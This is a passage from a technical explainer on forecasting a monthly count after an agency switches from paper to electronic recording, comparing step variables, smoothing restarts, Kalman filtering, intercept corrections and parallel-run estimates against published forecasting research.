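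Converting the data also lets the forecaster use an outside estimate of the shift, such as one from a parallel run. A precise estimate would lower the typical error from 67 to 60.5, but an estimate with a standard error above 31 gives no advantage. The estimate from a four-month run with two separate samples had a standard error of 42, and using it would raise the typical error to 72.

Even a large parallel run can give the wrong shift. The US labour force survey's pointed to a rise of about half a percentage point in the unemployment rate, which was apparently wrong. From January to May 1994, the main survey used the new method, while interviewers put the households in the test sample back on the old paper questionnaire. If the new method had caused the higher rate, the test sample should now have shown a lower rate than the main survey, but it still showed a higher one. Polivka and Miller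 concluded that something about the test sample itself might have raised the rate, such as different supervision or people knowing they were part of an experiment. Their later adjustment factors showed no statistically significant effect on the overall rate. A forecaster who had added half a point to all the old figures would have created a jump in a series that may not have had one.

### Conditions that favour each method

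The table assumes that the shift is large enough to matter.

| Situation | Method that suits it |
|---|---|
| No seasonal pattern, trend or carry-over of noise | Start afresh; a step variable gives the same forecast |
| Strong seasonal pattern and less than a year of new data | Step variable, with the old seasonal effects |
| Three or more years of new data | Either; start afresh if the old patterns look doubtful |
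| New system counts different events or reshuffles categories | Start afresh for each category; use the old data for the total if it still holds |
| Reliable estimate of the shift from a parallel run | Convert the old data, then forecast normally |

When a series is strongly seasonal and the recording change alters what is counted, modelling the break and starting afresh are both risky in the first year. The better choice depends on how much of the old seasonal pattern is likely to remain. In the example, the old December peak is worth using if more than about half of it remains.

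## Which value should the forecast start from?

The forecast for month 65 depends on an estimate of the current level, whether the forecaster models the break or drops the paper months. The four electronic figures, 1,150, 1,260, 1,170 and 1,220, can give several estimates. This comparison assumes that the shift is too large to ignore and that the new figures are reliable, although figures from the first months after a switch sometimes are not, as a later section explains.

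### The latest month or the average of four

The naïve forecast repeats the latest figure, 1,220. Its error includes both the noise in that figure and the noise in month 65. If the noise is independent from month to month and the level is steady, the MSFE is 2σ², and the typical error is σ√2, or about 85.

Averaging the new months shrinks the first of these two parts, and the typical error falls to 73 with two months, 69 with three and 67 with four. The typical error can't fall below 60, so averaging four months removes most of the avoidable error.

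In month 64 the choice changes the forecast by only 20, because the latest figure happened to be close to the average. Two months earlier the difference was 55. The naïve forecast would have been 1,260 and the average 1,205, and the next figure was 1,170.

An average also lags behind a trend. The average of months 61 to 64 estimates the level at the middle of that period, two and a half months before month 65. If the count is rising by 10 a month, the forecast will be 25 too low unless the forecaster adds 25. With only four new months, the forecaster has to estimate the trend from the paper records.

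*Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) describes the same difficulty in measuring a break. Colombia's estimated rate of informal employment rose by 2.78 percentage points in January 2001, when the series moved from a reconstruction to published figures. The paper fits a jump and a single slope to 24 months on each side of the break, because comparing the adjacent months would have amplified the noise and comparing annual averages would have mixed the break with a year of drift.

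### Exponential smoothing carried through the break

Many forecasters use exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of the level and moves it part of the way towards each new figure:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the smoothed level after month $t$, which is also the forecast for the next month, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the move. With α = 1, the forecast is the naïve forecast. The textbook section *Simple exponential smoothing* explains that the forecast is a weighted average of all past figures, with weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on going back in time.

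*Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, a teaching text from Portland State University, gives the usual range of α as about 0.1 to 0.3, because a forecast that adjusts by its full latest error overreacts to noise. After a recording change, an α in that range makes the forecast slow to reach the new level. If the smoothed level was 1,000 in the last paper month and α is 0.2, the four electronic figures move it to 1,030, 1,076, 1,095 and 1,120, so the forecast for month 65 is 80 below the average of the new months.

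After $k$ new months, the old level still has a weight of (1 − α)^k, so that fraction of the shift is missing from the forecast. With α = 0.2 and four months, the fraction is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the forecast misses 82 events of a 200-event shift. The shortfall drops below 10 events after 14 months.

The table shows how this lag affects the typical error for month 65. The last column gives the same method's typical error on a series whose level has not changed for a long time.

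| α | Shift still missing after four months | Typical error, month 65 | Typical error, settled series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 131 | 145 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 82 | 103 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 48 | 81 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 70 | 69 |
| 1 (naïve) | 0 | 85 | 85 |

A high α handles the break fairly well, but it makes the forecasts less accurate once the series is steady again. Software that chooses α automatically can cause this problem. A steady series needs an α close to zero, but a program that minimised the squared one-month-ahead errors over all 64 months of the example would choose about 0.3 because of the jump.

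### Restarting the smoothing at the break

The forecaster can instead discard the old smoothed level and start again in month 61. The simplest way is to set the level to the first electronic figure, 1,150, and continue with α = 0.2, which gives a forecast of 1,181. The first electronic month then gets 51 per cent of the weight, although it is the oldest of the four. The typical error is 70.

It is better to estimate the starting level from all the new figures. *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) describes how to do this for medical measurements. For a given α, the method uses the starting level that minimizes the sum of squared one-step errors, and recalculates it whenever a new figure arrives. With α = 0, the starting level is the average of the figures so far.

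In the example, with α = 0.2, this method gives a starting level of 1,198 and a forecast of 1,201. The four months get weights of 22, 23, 26 and 29 per cent, and the typical error is 67, the same as for the average. Adding 200 to the paper months and then smoothing the whole series would give almost the same forecast, 1,202.

### When the level itself moves

So far the new level has been steady, which favours the average. Real levels tend to wander, and then older figures become less relevant. The local level model describes this situation:

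$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_t$$

The level $\mu_t$ changes each month by a random amount $\eta_t$ with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the usual noise with variance σ². Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, a set of lecture slides, defines the ratio

$$q = \sigma_\eta^2 / \sigma^2$$

If q is 0, the level never moves. If σ² is 0, there is no noise and every change in the figures is a change in the level. With σ = 60 and q = 0.25, the level typically moves by 30 a month.

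The best forecast in this model comes from the Kalman filter, which works like exponential smoothing except that the size of the move changes from month to month. Write $g_t$ for the fraction of the gap that the filter closes in month $t$, and $p_t$ for the variance of the level estimate just before that month's figure arrives. Then

$$g_t = \frac{p_t}{p_t + \sigma^2}, \qquad p_{t+1} = g_t\,\sigma^2 + \sigma_\eta^2$$

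A new figure moves the estimate of the level more when that estimate is less certain. Koopman starts the filter with a variance of ten million times σ², which in effect assumes no knowledge of the level. A forecaster can reset the filter the same way in the month of the switch.

After the reset, the first fraction is practically 1, so the level estimate becomes the first electronic figure. Its variance is then σ², and the level may move before the next month, so $p$ becomes σ²(1 + q). The second fraction is therefore (1 + q)/(2 + q), and after that

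$$g_{t+1} = \frac{g_t + q}{g_t + q + 1}$$

If q is 0, the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, giving the running average of the new months. If q is very large, they all stay close to 1, giving the naïve forecast.

With q = 0.25, the fractions are 1, 0.556, 0.446 and 0.410. The estimated level starts at 1,150 and moves to 1,211, 1,193 and 1,204. In the last estimate, the latest month has 41 per cent of the weight and the first month has 15 per cent. As more months arrive, the fraction settles at 0.39, and from then on the filter is ordinary exponential smoothing with α = 0.39.

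| q | Typical monthly move in the level | Forecast from the filter | Typical error: latest value | Typical error: average of four | Typical error: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 85 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 1,204 | 90 | 79 | 77 |
| 1 | 60 | 1,209 | 104 | 106 | 97 |
| 4 | 120 | 1,214 | 147 | 177 | 145 |

The point at which the latest value overtakes the average can be worked out exactly. The latest value has an MSFE of σ²(2 + q), because the level moves once between months 64 and 65. The average of four misses all of that move, three-quarters of the one before, then half and a quarter. The squares of these fractions add up to 1.875, so its MSFE is σ²(1.25 + 1.875q). The two are equal when q is 6/7, or 0.86. For $n$ new months, the latest value wins when

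$$q > \frac{6}{2n - 1}$$

The threshold is 2 with two new months and 0.26 with 12. A plain average of all the new months is therefore a good starting value soon after the switch but becomes out of date as the record grows. With q = 0.25 and 12 electronic months, its typical error is 89, compared with 77 for the filter. The methods rank the same for forecasts several months ahead, because later moves in the level add the same amount to every method's MSFE.

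The paper months can help to estimate q, provided that the recording change did not alter the noise or the way the level moves. Koopman shows that in this model the changes in consecutive months have a correlation of −1/(q + 2), which is −0.50 for a steady level, −0.44 when q is 0.25 and −0.33 when q is 1. An estimate of this correlation from 60 months has a standard error of about 0.1, so the paper months could rule out a level that moves a lot but could not distinguish q = 0 from q = 0.25. With only four new months this hardly matters, since the average is nearly as accurate as the filter in both cases.

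### Correcting the old model's forecasts

A forecaster may lack the time or means to refit a model fitted to the paper months. Economists often adjust the forecasts from such a model with an intercept correction. Castle and Hendry describe this as adding a recent forecast error to the model's intercept to put the forecast "back on track".

In the simplest case, the old model forecasts 1,000 every month. The electronic figures exceeded this by 150, 260, 170 and 220. Adding the latest difference to 1,000 gives 1,220, which is the naïve forecast, and adding the average difference gives 1,200, which is the average of the electronic figures. Each correction therefore has the same typical error as the starting value it reproduces.

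The correction is more useful when the old model captures a pattern worth keeping, such as a December peak. If the model forecasts 1,150 for December, adding the average miss gives 1,350, the same forecast as with the additive step variable.

The noise may also carry over from month to month, as in the autoregression with an intercept of 400, a persistence of 0.6 and an old level of 1,000. Its uncorrected forecast for month 65 is 400 + 0.6 × 1,220 = 1,132, because it pulls the series back towards 1,000. Its forecast for month 64 was 400 + 0.6 × 1,170 = 1,102, which was 118 below the actual value of 1,220. Adding 118 to the month-65 forecast gives 1,250.

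Differencing the fitted model leads to the same number. The forecaster subtracts the model's equation for one month from its equation for the next, which removes the intercept of 400 that the recording change had made wrong. What remains is

$$\hat y_{T+1} = y_T + 0.6\,(y_T - y_{T-1}) = 1{,}220 + 0.6 \times 50 = 1{,}250$$

Castle and colleagues, in their overview of forecasting after breaks, prove that the two procedures are equivalent in general.

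Both procedures make the forecast noisier. The latest miss includes the latest month's noise as well as the effect of the shift, so the correction doubles the part of the MSFE that comes from noise. Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, trace this finding to Clements and Hendry's 1996 work, which showed that intercept corrections can reduce bias while increasing variance. Averaging the last $m$ misses lowers the multiplier on the noise part from 2 to $1 + 1/m$.

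The average miss should leave out the month of the switch if the model uses the previous month's figure. In month 61 the autoregression misses the whole shift of 200, apart from noise. In later months the previous month's figure is also electronic, so the autoregression misses only 40 per cent of the shift, or 80. The misses in months 62 to 64 were 170, 14 and 118, which average 101 and give a forecast of 1,233. Including month 61 raises the forecast to 1,245. With so few months to average, even the forecast without month 61 is well above the 1,205 from the regression with the step variable.

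Some economic forecasters difference twice, which means they forecast that the next change will equal the last one. In *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, Hendry (2005) uses an example based on the demand for money in Britain to explain why this can work. The series moves a tenth of the way towards its long-run level each period, and the long-run level shifts by 50 per cent. A model tied to the old level then makes a one-step error of 5 per cent, more than three times the usual noise of 1.5 per cent, and repeats it in every period after that. The average error of the twice-differenced forecast falls to about 0.5 per cent one period after the break.

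That series takes many periods to reach its new level, whereas a recording change moves the count at once. In the running example, the last change in the monthly count was +50, so the forecast would be 1,270. It contains twice the noise of month 64 and the noise of month 63, so its typical error is σ√6, or 147.

Forecasters have since averaged over several periods. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, study a class of these smoothed forecasts when the latest data contain shifts, one-off shocks or measurement errors. Castle and Hendry show that using the last four growth rates instead of one greatly narrows the range of likely outcomes, though the forecast may take longer to adjust to a new shift.

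Castle and colleagues forecast annual British output growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011, during and after the recession. A plain autoregression had a root MSFE of 1.65 percentage points, and its forecasts were 1.13 points too high on average. Adding the last forecast error to each new forecast reduced these figures to 0.98 and 0.10. A smoothed forecast built on a simpler autoregression had a root MSFE of 1.35 when it averaged two quarters and 1.80 when it averaged four. Growth fell and then recovered over this period, so figures from a year earlier were soon out of date. Once a recording change is complete, the level stays where it is, so longer averages do much less harm to accuracy.

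The corrections made the unemployment forecasts worse for 2009 to 2014, when there was no clear shift. In one model they raised the root MSFE from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points.

Castle and colleagues also warn that a single figure after a break looks the same as a measurement error. If the first electronic figure of 1,150 reflected the new system, the forecaster should raise the next forecast, but if someone had entered a batch of forms twice, the old forecast should stand. An announced change of method makes the new system a much more likely explanation than an error. When many such changes arrive without warning, forecasters may prefer methods that always adapt quickly. *The Value of Robust Statistical Forecasts in the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) describes short-term forecasts of cases and deaths, in series that were repeatedly disrupted by measurement errors and changes in definitions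 and testing.

### The same month last year, scaled up

For a seasonal series, many people simply forecast that next December will equal last December. The recording change spoils this method for exactly one year, since after that, as *SynForecast* (2026) also notes, the break no longer lies within the last season. During that year the forecaster can scale the old figure by the ratio of the new months to the same months a year earlier:

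$$\hat y_{\text{Dec}} = y_{\text{last Dec}} \times \frac{\text{average of the new months}}{\text{average of the same months last year}}$$

Suppose again that the agency switched in August, so month 65 is December. The last December recorded on paper had a value of 1,150, and August to November of that year averaged 1,000. The forecast is 1,150 × 1,200/1,000 = 1,380, the same as from the proportional step model. Comparing the same calendar months cancels the seasonal pattern, so August to November need not be typical of the year.

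The ratio includes both the recording effect and any real growth over the year, and the forecast should include both. For US overseas arrivals, the ratio for January to April 2014 was 1.096, so a forecaster could have forecast May 2014 by multiplying the May 2013 count by 1.096.

The method needs only a calculator, but it relies on a single past December. If that December was unusually high, the forecast will be too. In the example, the typical error is about 108 when the shift is proportional. When the shift is additive, the forecaster should add the difference of 200 instead of multiplying. The typical error is then 95, compared with 73 for the step model that used five paper years. Averaging several past Decembers, and the same autumn months from those years, closes most of this gap.

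The scaling must stop once last year's figure comes from the new system. Suppose the forecaster is predicting the second electronic August and still compares the latest four months, April to July, with the same months a year earlier. Those earlier months were recorded on paper, so the ratio is still about 1.2. But last August's figure was already electronic, at about 1,200, so multiplying it by 1.2 gives 1,440, which is 240 too high.

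### Combining a parallel run with the first new figures

A forecaster can use a parallel run to estimate the new level before the switch. Suppose the agency tested the electronic system in a sample of offices and estimated that it would raise the national count by 180, with a standard error of 40. The average under the paper system is 1,000, with a variance of 60, so the predicted new level is 1,180, with a variance of 40² + 60 = 1,660.

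The forecaster can then update this estimate with the new figures, using the Kalman formula with $p$ = 1,660 in place of the near-infinite starting variance. In the first electronic month, the fraction is 1,660/(1,660 + 3,600), or 32 per cent, so the figure of 1,150 lowers the estimate from 1,180 to 1,171. If the level is steady, the forecaster can get the same answer after $n$ months by weighting the run and the electronic average in inverse proportion to their variances. After four months, the weights are 35 per cent for the run and 65 per cent for the electronic average, which gives a forecast of 1,193.

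| Electronic months so far | Typical error, new figures only | Typical error, parallel run and new figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 73 |
| 1 | 85 | 69 |
| 2 | 73 | 67 |
| 4 | 67 | 65 |
| 12 | 62 | 62 |

A parallel run with a standard error of 40 would be a poor replacement for the four electronic months, but combining the two still improves the forecast. The run helps most with the first electronic month, when the only other figure available is the old level of 1,000.

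These gains depend on an accurate standard error. The standard error from a parallel run measures chance variation but not faults in the test itself, such as those Polivka and Miller suspected in the US labour force survey. If the run overstated the shift by 100, the forecast after four months would be 35 too high. The forecaster can check the run against the new figures. Here the gap between 1,180 and 1,200 is much smaller than its standard error of about 51. If the run had predicted 1,050, the gap would have been about three standard errors, and the forecaster should have given the run far less weight or none.

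Other places that have already switched can supply a similar estimate. Wang and Eck's *postshock*, a package for the statistical language R, is designed for a known shock whose effect on the series has not yet appeared. It estimates the effects of past shocks in comparable cases and adds their weighted average to the ordinary forecast. One option they describe is weighting by inverse variance. If two neighbouring regions saw rises of 18 per cent and 24 per cent, with standard errors of 3 and 6 points, the weights would be 80 and 20 per cent. The expected rise would be 19.2 per cent, and the forecast for the first electronic month would be 1,192.

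Inverse-variance weights favour the most precisely measured case, even if it is the least similar. The package can instead choose weights so that the weighted past cases resemble the new one before the shock. In Wang and Eck's example, a financial series for the oil company ConocoPhillips, the unadjusted forecast was 39.1. Weighting by similarity, which used only two of the five past episodes, raised it to 39.8, whereas weighting all five equally raised it to 44.7.

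## What have forecasting experiments found?

The error calculations for the running example assume a steady level and independent noise. Researchers have tested forecasting methods on more realistic simulated and real series, but mostly with unannounced breaks, such as recessions. Some of their results apply directly to a recording change, while others hold only when the forecaster doesn't know when the break happened.

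### The same series with and without a shift

The most direct test comes from Nixtla, a forecasting software company. For *SynForecast*, its researchers simulated 300 monthly series of 144 months and made a copy of each that differed only by one lasting shift in level. The shift was three times the series' typical standard deviation, close to the jump of 200 (3.3σ) in the running example. They repeated the test with five sets of series.

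Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both copies using only the figures. The first repeated the value from the same month of the previous year. The second was AutoETS, a form of exponential smoothing that selects trend and seasonal terms automatically. The third was NHITS, a small neural network that used only the latest 18 months as input.

The researchers measured accuracy as the average size of the forecast errors divided by the average change between the same months of consecutive years in the earlier data. Without a shift, the scores were 1.01 for the same-month method, 0.81 for AutoETS and 0.72 for the network. The table shows how much the shift added to these scores.

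| Position of the shift | Same month last year | AutoETS | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast origin | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

The same-month method misses the shift whenever it copies a month recorded the old way. This happens in 12 of the 18 forecasts when six months have been recorded the new way, and in 17 when only one has. The added error is proportional to the number of forecasts that miss the shift, and would be about 1.71 if all 18 did.

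AutoETS coped well once it had six new months, when its score rose only from 0.81 to 0.96. With one new month it missed most of the shift, because a single high figure could be an unusual month. A forecaster who has read the agency's announcement knows that the shift will last. The announcement also tells the forecaster about a shift that falls after the forecast origin, which no method can foresee from the figures alone. The running example, with four new months, lies between two of the cases tested.

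After six years, the shift still made AutoETS about 9 per cent less accurate. This fits the earlier point that a jump in the history leads such software to smooth too lightly. Converting the old months to the new basis first should recover most of the lost accuracy.

The neural network did badly when its 18-month window contained both levels. The increase of 0.33 for a shift 18 months back has a standard error of 0.23, so it could be due to chance.

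Nixtla's researchers have a stake in the software, and two of them helped create NHITS. However, the results do not favor NHITS, and they follow from how much history each method uses. The test covers only one size of shift, and none of the methods used a step variable or restarted at the break.

### Forecasting from a short record

The same researchers also measured how much starting afresh reduces forecast accuracy. They used monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and kept either the whole history or only the last 36 months.

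The scores for the two histories are not directly comparable, because the scale used to calculate them changes with the data. The same-month forecast is identical for both histories, so dividing by its score removes the difference. AutoETS had 0.83 times the error of the same-month method with 36 months of data and 0.76 times with the full history, so dropping the older data raised its error by about 9 per cent. In the running example with a December peak, the corresponding increase after 36 months was 8 per cent.

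The neural network performed much worse with 36 months of data. Pretraining it on simulated series reduced its error by 26 per cent, but its score was still 1.50, against 1.39 for the same-month method and 1.15 for AutoETS. A forecaster who drops the old data is probably better off with a simple method.

### Knowing the date or searching for it

Castle and colleagues ran simulations that show how much knowing the date of a change improves a forecast. They generated 10,000 series of 45 observations from an autoregression with a persistence of 0.9 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The intercept fell after observation 30 and returned to its old value after observation 40. The table gives the typical error in forecasting observation 46.

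| Fall in the intercept | Shift ignored | Dates known | Steps found by search | Shift ignored, differenced forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

When the dates of the shift were known, the typical error never exceeded 1.08, however large the shift. A program that searched for the dates did nearly as well for the largest shifts but much worse for moderate ones. When the intercept fell by 2, the search found the start of the shift in 36 per cent of the series and the end in 20 per cent. Searching was then worse than ignoring the shift, probably because a model that includes only one of the two steps ends up at the wrong level.

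For the smallest fall, ignoring the shift gave better forecasts than modelling it at the known dates, which agrees with the break-even calculation for small shifts. The differenced forecast, which starts from the latest figure, gave some protection against large shifts but was always worse than modelling the shift at the known dates.

The design differs slightly from a recording change because the series moved slowly towards its new level and later returned. A clean jump in the published figures should be easier to date. But persistence stayed constant, as it usually does when an agency changes its method, so knowing the dates should also help in forecasting after a recording change.

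### Step variables that made forecasts worse

One result from the same research seems to be evidence against step variables. When Castle and colleagues added steps for the Covid lockdowns to the model of monthly UK output mentioned earlier, its forecasts became worse than those of a plain autoregression. They first suspected that persistence had changed during the lockdowns, but allowing it to change did not correct the forecasts, so they concluded that changed persistence was not the cause.

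Removing all the steps and keeping only variables for March and April 2020 worked better. In an autoregression, a variable for a single month has an effect that fades over time, whereas a step moves the level until another step reverses it, so the steps were unsuited to a slump from which the economy recovered. With only the two monthly variables, the estimated persistence was 0.79, almost the same as the plain model's 0.80.

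A step is the right shape for a lasting recording change, so the UK output result is a poor reason to avoid one in that case. It is a better reason to avoid using a step for a one-month surge, such as the one that occurs when reports start to arrive sooner.

Persistence did matter in other tests. In simulations where it fell from 0.9 to 0.5 for ten observations, the typical error was 2.45 for a model that ignored the change and 3.45 for one that included only steps. Letting persistence change at the same dates reduced the error to 1.53.

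Two annual British series gave mixed results. Castle and colleagues fitted the models to data for 1862 to 2009 and forecast the years that followed:

- For unemployment, the typical error was 0.67 percentage points without steps and 0.65 with seven of them. It fell to 0.40 when they replaced the 1974 step with a change in persistence.
- For wage growth, adding steps and two single-year variables raised the typical error from 1.89 to 3.36 points. Letting the effect of past inflation change during the 1970s oil crisis reduced it to 2.59, but a simple autoregression had an error of only 1.68.

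These cases are less relevant to a recording change, which seldom alters persistence.

### Watching for breaks or always favouring recent data

Economic forecasters often have to decide whether a break has happened at all. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared two approaches. In the first, the forecaster monitors the series by testing for a break every period and, after finding one, moves gradually from a model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to the data after the break. In the second, the forecaster uses methods that always favour recent data, such as a rolling window of fixed length or an average of the forecasts from every possible window.

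The first simulated series had one shift in the intercept and no persistence, so the level jumped at once. Forecasting began at observation 100, the break came at 110 and the test ended at 150. The table shows each method's typical error divided by that of an autoregression fitted to all the data.

| Method | Largest shift | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with a changeover of 20 periods | 0.82 | 1.00 |
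| Last 60 observations | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Average over all windows | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Exponential weights, 0.05 on the latest figure | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Exponential weights, average of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Last 20 observations | 0.58 | 1.09 |

Monitoring did no harm when nothing had changed, but it helped least when the shift was large. The method assumes that the break happened when the test detected it, then waits five periods before using the new model. When a switch is announced, the forecaster knows its date and does not have to wait for a test to detect it. Eklund and colleagues say that the benefits of choosing the window well may be large when the date is known. Their poor results for monitoring therefore do not count against modelling a recording change.

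They then tested the methods on 94 British and 97 American quarterly series. A standard test found breaks in 33 of the British series but only six of the American ones. For Britain from 2000 to 2008, averaging over windows reduced the typical error by 10 per cent on average, while monitoring reduced it by 2 to 3 per cent. For the United States, averaging increased the error by 3 per cent from 1975 to 1986 but reduced it by 5 per cent from 1998 to 2008.

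Methods that adapt faster were riskier. In the most recent American period, the average of the three heavier exponential weights had errors 31 per cent larger on average than the plain autoregression's, and almost 16 times as large for one series. Monitoring was no more than 5 per cent worse than the plain autoregression for any British series. A forecaster who expects unannounced changes may reasonably accept small gains to avoid such failures. After a recording change, restarting at the known date is safer than using a permanently short memory.

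### How often breaks matter in economic series

Many breaks in economic data are too small to matter for forecasting. Boot and Pick developed a test for the breaks that do matter and applied it to FRED-MD, a large collection of American economic and financial series. The usual test found two to three times as many breaks as theirs. Allowing for only the breaks that their test found gave a substantially lower average squared error than allowing for every break that the usual test found. Their result helps explain why Stock and Watson, in 1996, found many breaks in economic series but little effect on forecasts.

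The proportion does not apply to recording changes, because Boot and Pick searched for breaks at unknown dates, and the breaks they found had many causes. A change in how an agency records data may have no effect on a count, or it may multiply it by 27, as with HIV reports in Indianapolis. As in Boot and Pick's study, though, a statistically significant jump may not be worth allowing for in a forecast.

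Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, compared eight models that allow for breaks with at least seven that do not. They used 39 quarterly and 21 monthly series from 1959 to 2011, most of which contained breaks. No model was consistently best. Modelling the breaks formally was important in many cases, but simple rolling windows did well in many others.

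The ranking also depended on the measure of accuracy. Models with breaks generally had smaller typical errors, but those without breaks often did better when the score covered the whole range of predicted outcomes. Someone who needs a range as well as a single figure might therefore choose a different model.

Much of the difficulty in that study comes from having to predict future breaks. Some of the models assume that the level after the next break will resemble the average of all past levels, and others that it will be close to the latest one. Once a recording change has happened, the forecaster doesn't need such an assumption. The old level helps predict the new one only if the forecaster knows something about how the two recording methods differ.

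### Pretrained forecasting models

Some newer forecasting models are large neural networks that developers train once on many series, so that a forecaster can apply them to a new series without fitting anything. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, alongside 18 other models. They used six datasets on energy, electricity use and weather, recorded at least hourly. Each model read 336 past values and forecast the next 96, once from clean data and once after the researchers had inserted a fault into those past values.

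On clean data, TimesFM came second of the 21 models, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th. The table shows how much three of the four types of fault increased the squared error. The fourth type, which broke the links between related series, had almost no effect.

| Model | Squared error, clean data | Brief shock | Changed pattern with gaps in the data | Sensor failure that spreads to other series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
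| TimesFM | 0.52 | +8% | +87,200% | +10,200% |
| Chronos | 0.61 | +3% | +69,000% | +5,800% |
| Moirai | 0.68 | +2% | +45,800% | +4,900% |
| Repeating the last value | 1.24 | 0% | +27,400% | +2,100% |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 0.73 | 0% | +9% | +8% |

The changed pattern seems close to a recording change, since it could include a new level, trend and seasonal pattern. But Zhao and colleagues always scored the forecasts against the original, unaltered future. In the running example, they would give a model the four electronic figures and count a forecast of 1,000 as correct. A forecast of 1,200, which matches the new level, would be scored as 200 too high.

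The LSTM's small losses therefore do not show that it would forecast well after a lasting change in recording, because a model can score well in this test by barely reacting to the latest data. The pretrained models' large losses may be partly because they adjust readily to a new level, as they should after a lasting change. Zhao and colleagues also say that a few extreme cases dominate the average errors. The results are more informative about temporary faults, such as a batch of forms entered twice, after which the series returns to its old level.

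Pretrained models can now also use information about the future. Chronos-2, TimesFM-3.0 and the models in *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) accept related series alongside the one to forecast. These related series can include values already known for the coming months, such as planned promotions. Supplying such known values raised the accuracy score of t0-alpha, one of the *t0* models, by 6.3 points over 30 tasks. Related series with only past values raised it by 2.7 points. Its score on the whole benchmark was 42.2.

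A step variable fits this format, because the forecaster knows that it will stay at 1 for as long as the agency keeps the new system. But the gains that Meyer and colleagues measured are weak evidence that it would help, because they are averages over many tasks and were concentrated where the extra series plausibly drives the one being forecast. In the running example, the step variable would have been 1 for only four months, so the model would have four figures from which to learn its effect. Their models also read data in blocks of 32 values, so the 64 months would fill two blocks, with the four electronic months at the end of the second.

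## How uncertain is the forecast, and what if the switch is unfinished?

A forecast of 1,200 for month 65 will almost certainly not be exactly right, and anyone planning staff or budgets around it needs to know how large the error could be. Forecasters usually give a 95 per cent range, which should contain the outcome 19 times out of 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range extends 1.96 times the typical error on either side of the forecast.

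### Building the range from its parts

If σ is known to be 60 and the level is steady, the forecast from the four-month average has a typical error of 67, so the range is 1,200 ± 131, or 1,069 to 1,331. The forecast variance is 4,500, of which 3,600 comes from the noise in month 65 and 900 from the error in the starting level.

If the other sources of error are independent, their variances add in the same way. The table shows how the errors combine to give the range for the December forecast of 1,365, which is the midpoint between the additive and proportional versions.

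| Source of error | Variance | Range so far |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the month itself | 3,600 | ±118 |
| Starting level from four months | 900 | ±131 |
| December effect from five paper years | 900 | ±144 |
| Additive or proportional shift | 225 | ±147 |
| A further recording effect, typically 30 events | 900 | ±158 |

The last row is based on judgement, because the agency's next software change cannot be predicted from the series. Past updates to similar systems give some idea of what to expect.

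Noise causes most of the uncertainty in a forecast for a single month, but error in the starting level causes most of it in a yearly total. Noise partly cancels over 12 months, while an error in the starting level repeats every month. For a series with no seasonal pattern, the variance of the total is 12 × 3,600 from noise plus 12² × 900 from the starting level. The range for the total is 14,400 ± 815, twice as wide as the ±407 from noise alone.

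If the level wanders, the range also widens the further ahead the forecast goes. If the level typically moves by 30 a month, the Kalman filter's range is ±152 for month 65 and ±247 for month 76.

### How the break inflates the estimated noise

A forecaster who ignores the switch gets a range that is both wider and in the wrong place. Software estimates σ from how far the months lie from the fitted level, here the overall average of 1,012.5. The electronic months lie nearly 190 above it, and the software treats that gap as noise. The estimated variance becomes roughly

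$$\sigma^2 + \frac{n_1 n_2}{T^2}\,\delta^2 = 3{,}600 + \frac{60 \times 4}{64^2} \times 200^2 \approx 5{,}940$$

so the estimated σ is 77 instead of 60. The range is about 860 to 1,165. If the true level is 1,200, month 65 will fall inside that range only about 28 per cent of the time. The inflation is greatest when the old and new months are equal in number, at which point the estimated σ would be 117.

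A step variable removes the jump from this calculation, so the 60 paper months can help estimate σ even though they don't affect the forecast level. The four electronic figures alone give an estimate of 50, but they are consistent with any σ from about 28 to 185. Allowing for that uncertainty widens the forecast range to ±177.

Estimating σ from the paper months assumes that the noise has not changed. If the noise grew by 20 per cent along with the count, σ is 72 and the range is ±158. If the new system doubled the noise, the range is ±263.

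### When only some offices have switched

Suppose a series stood at 1,000 a month before the change, and offices that produce 40 per cent of that volume have switched and now record 20 per cent more. Their count has risen from 400 to 480 while the other offices still record 600, so the level is 1,080. Once every office has switched, it will be 1,200. A forecast that starts from today's level will be 120 too low by then, even if the estimate of today's level is exact.

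If the agency has published a rollout schedule, the forecaster can add the part of the shift that is still to come:

$$F_{T+h} = L_T + \beta\,(p_{T+h} - p_T)$$

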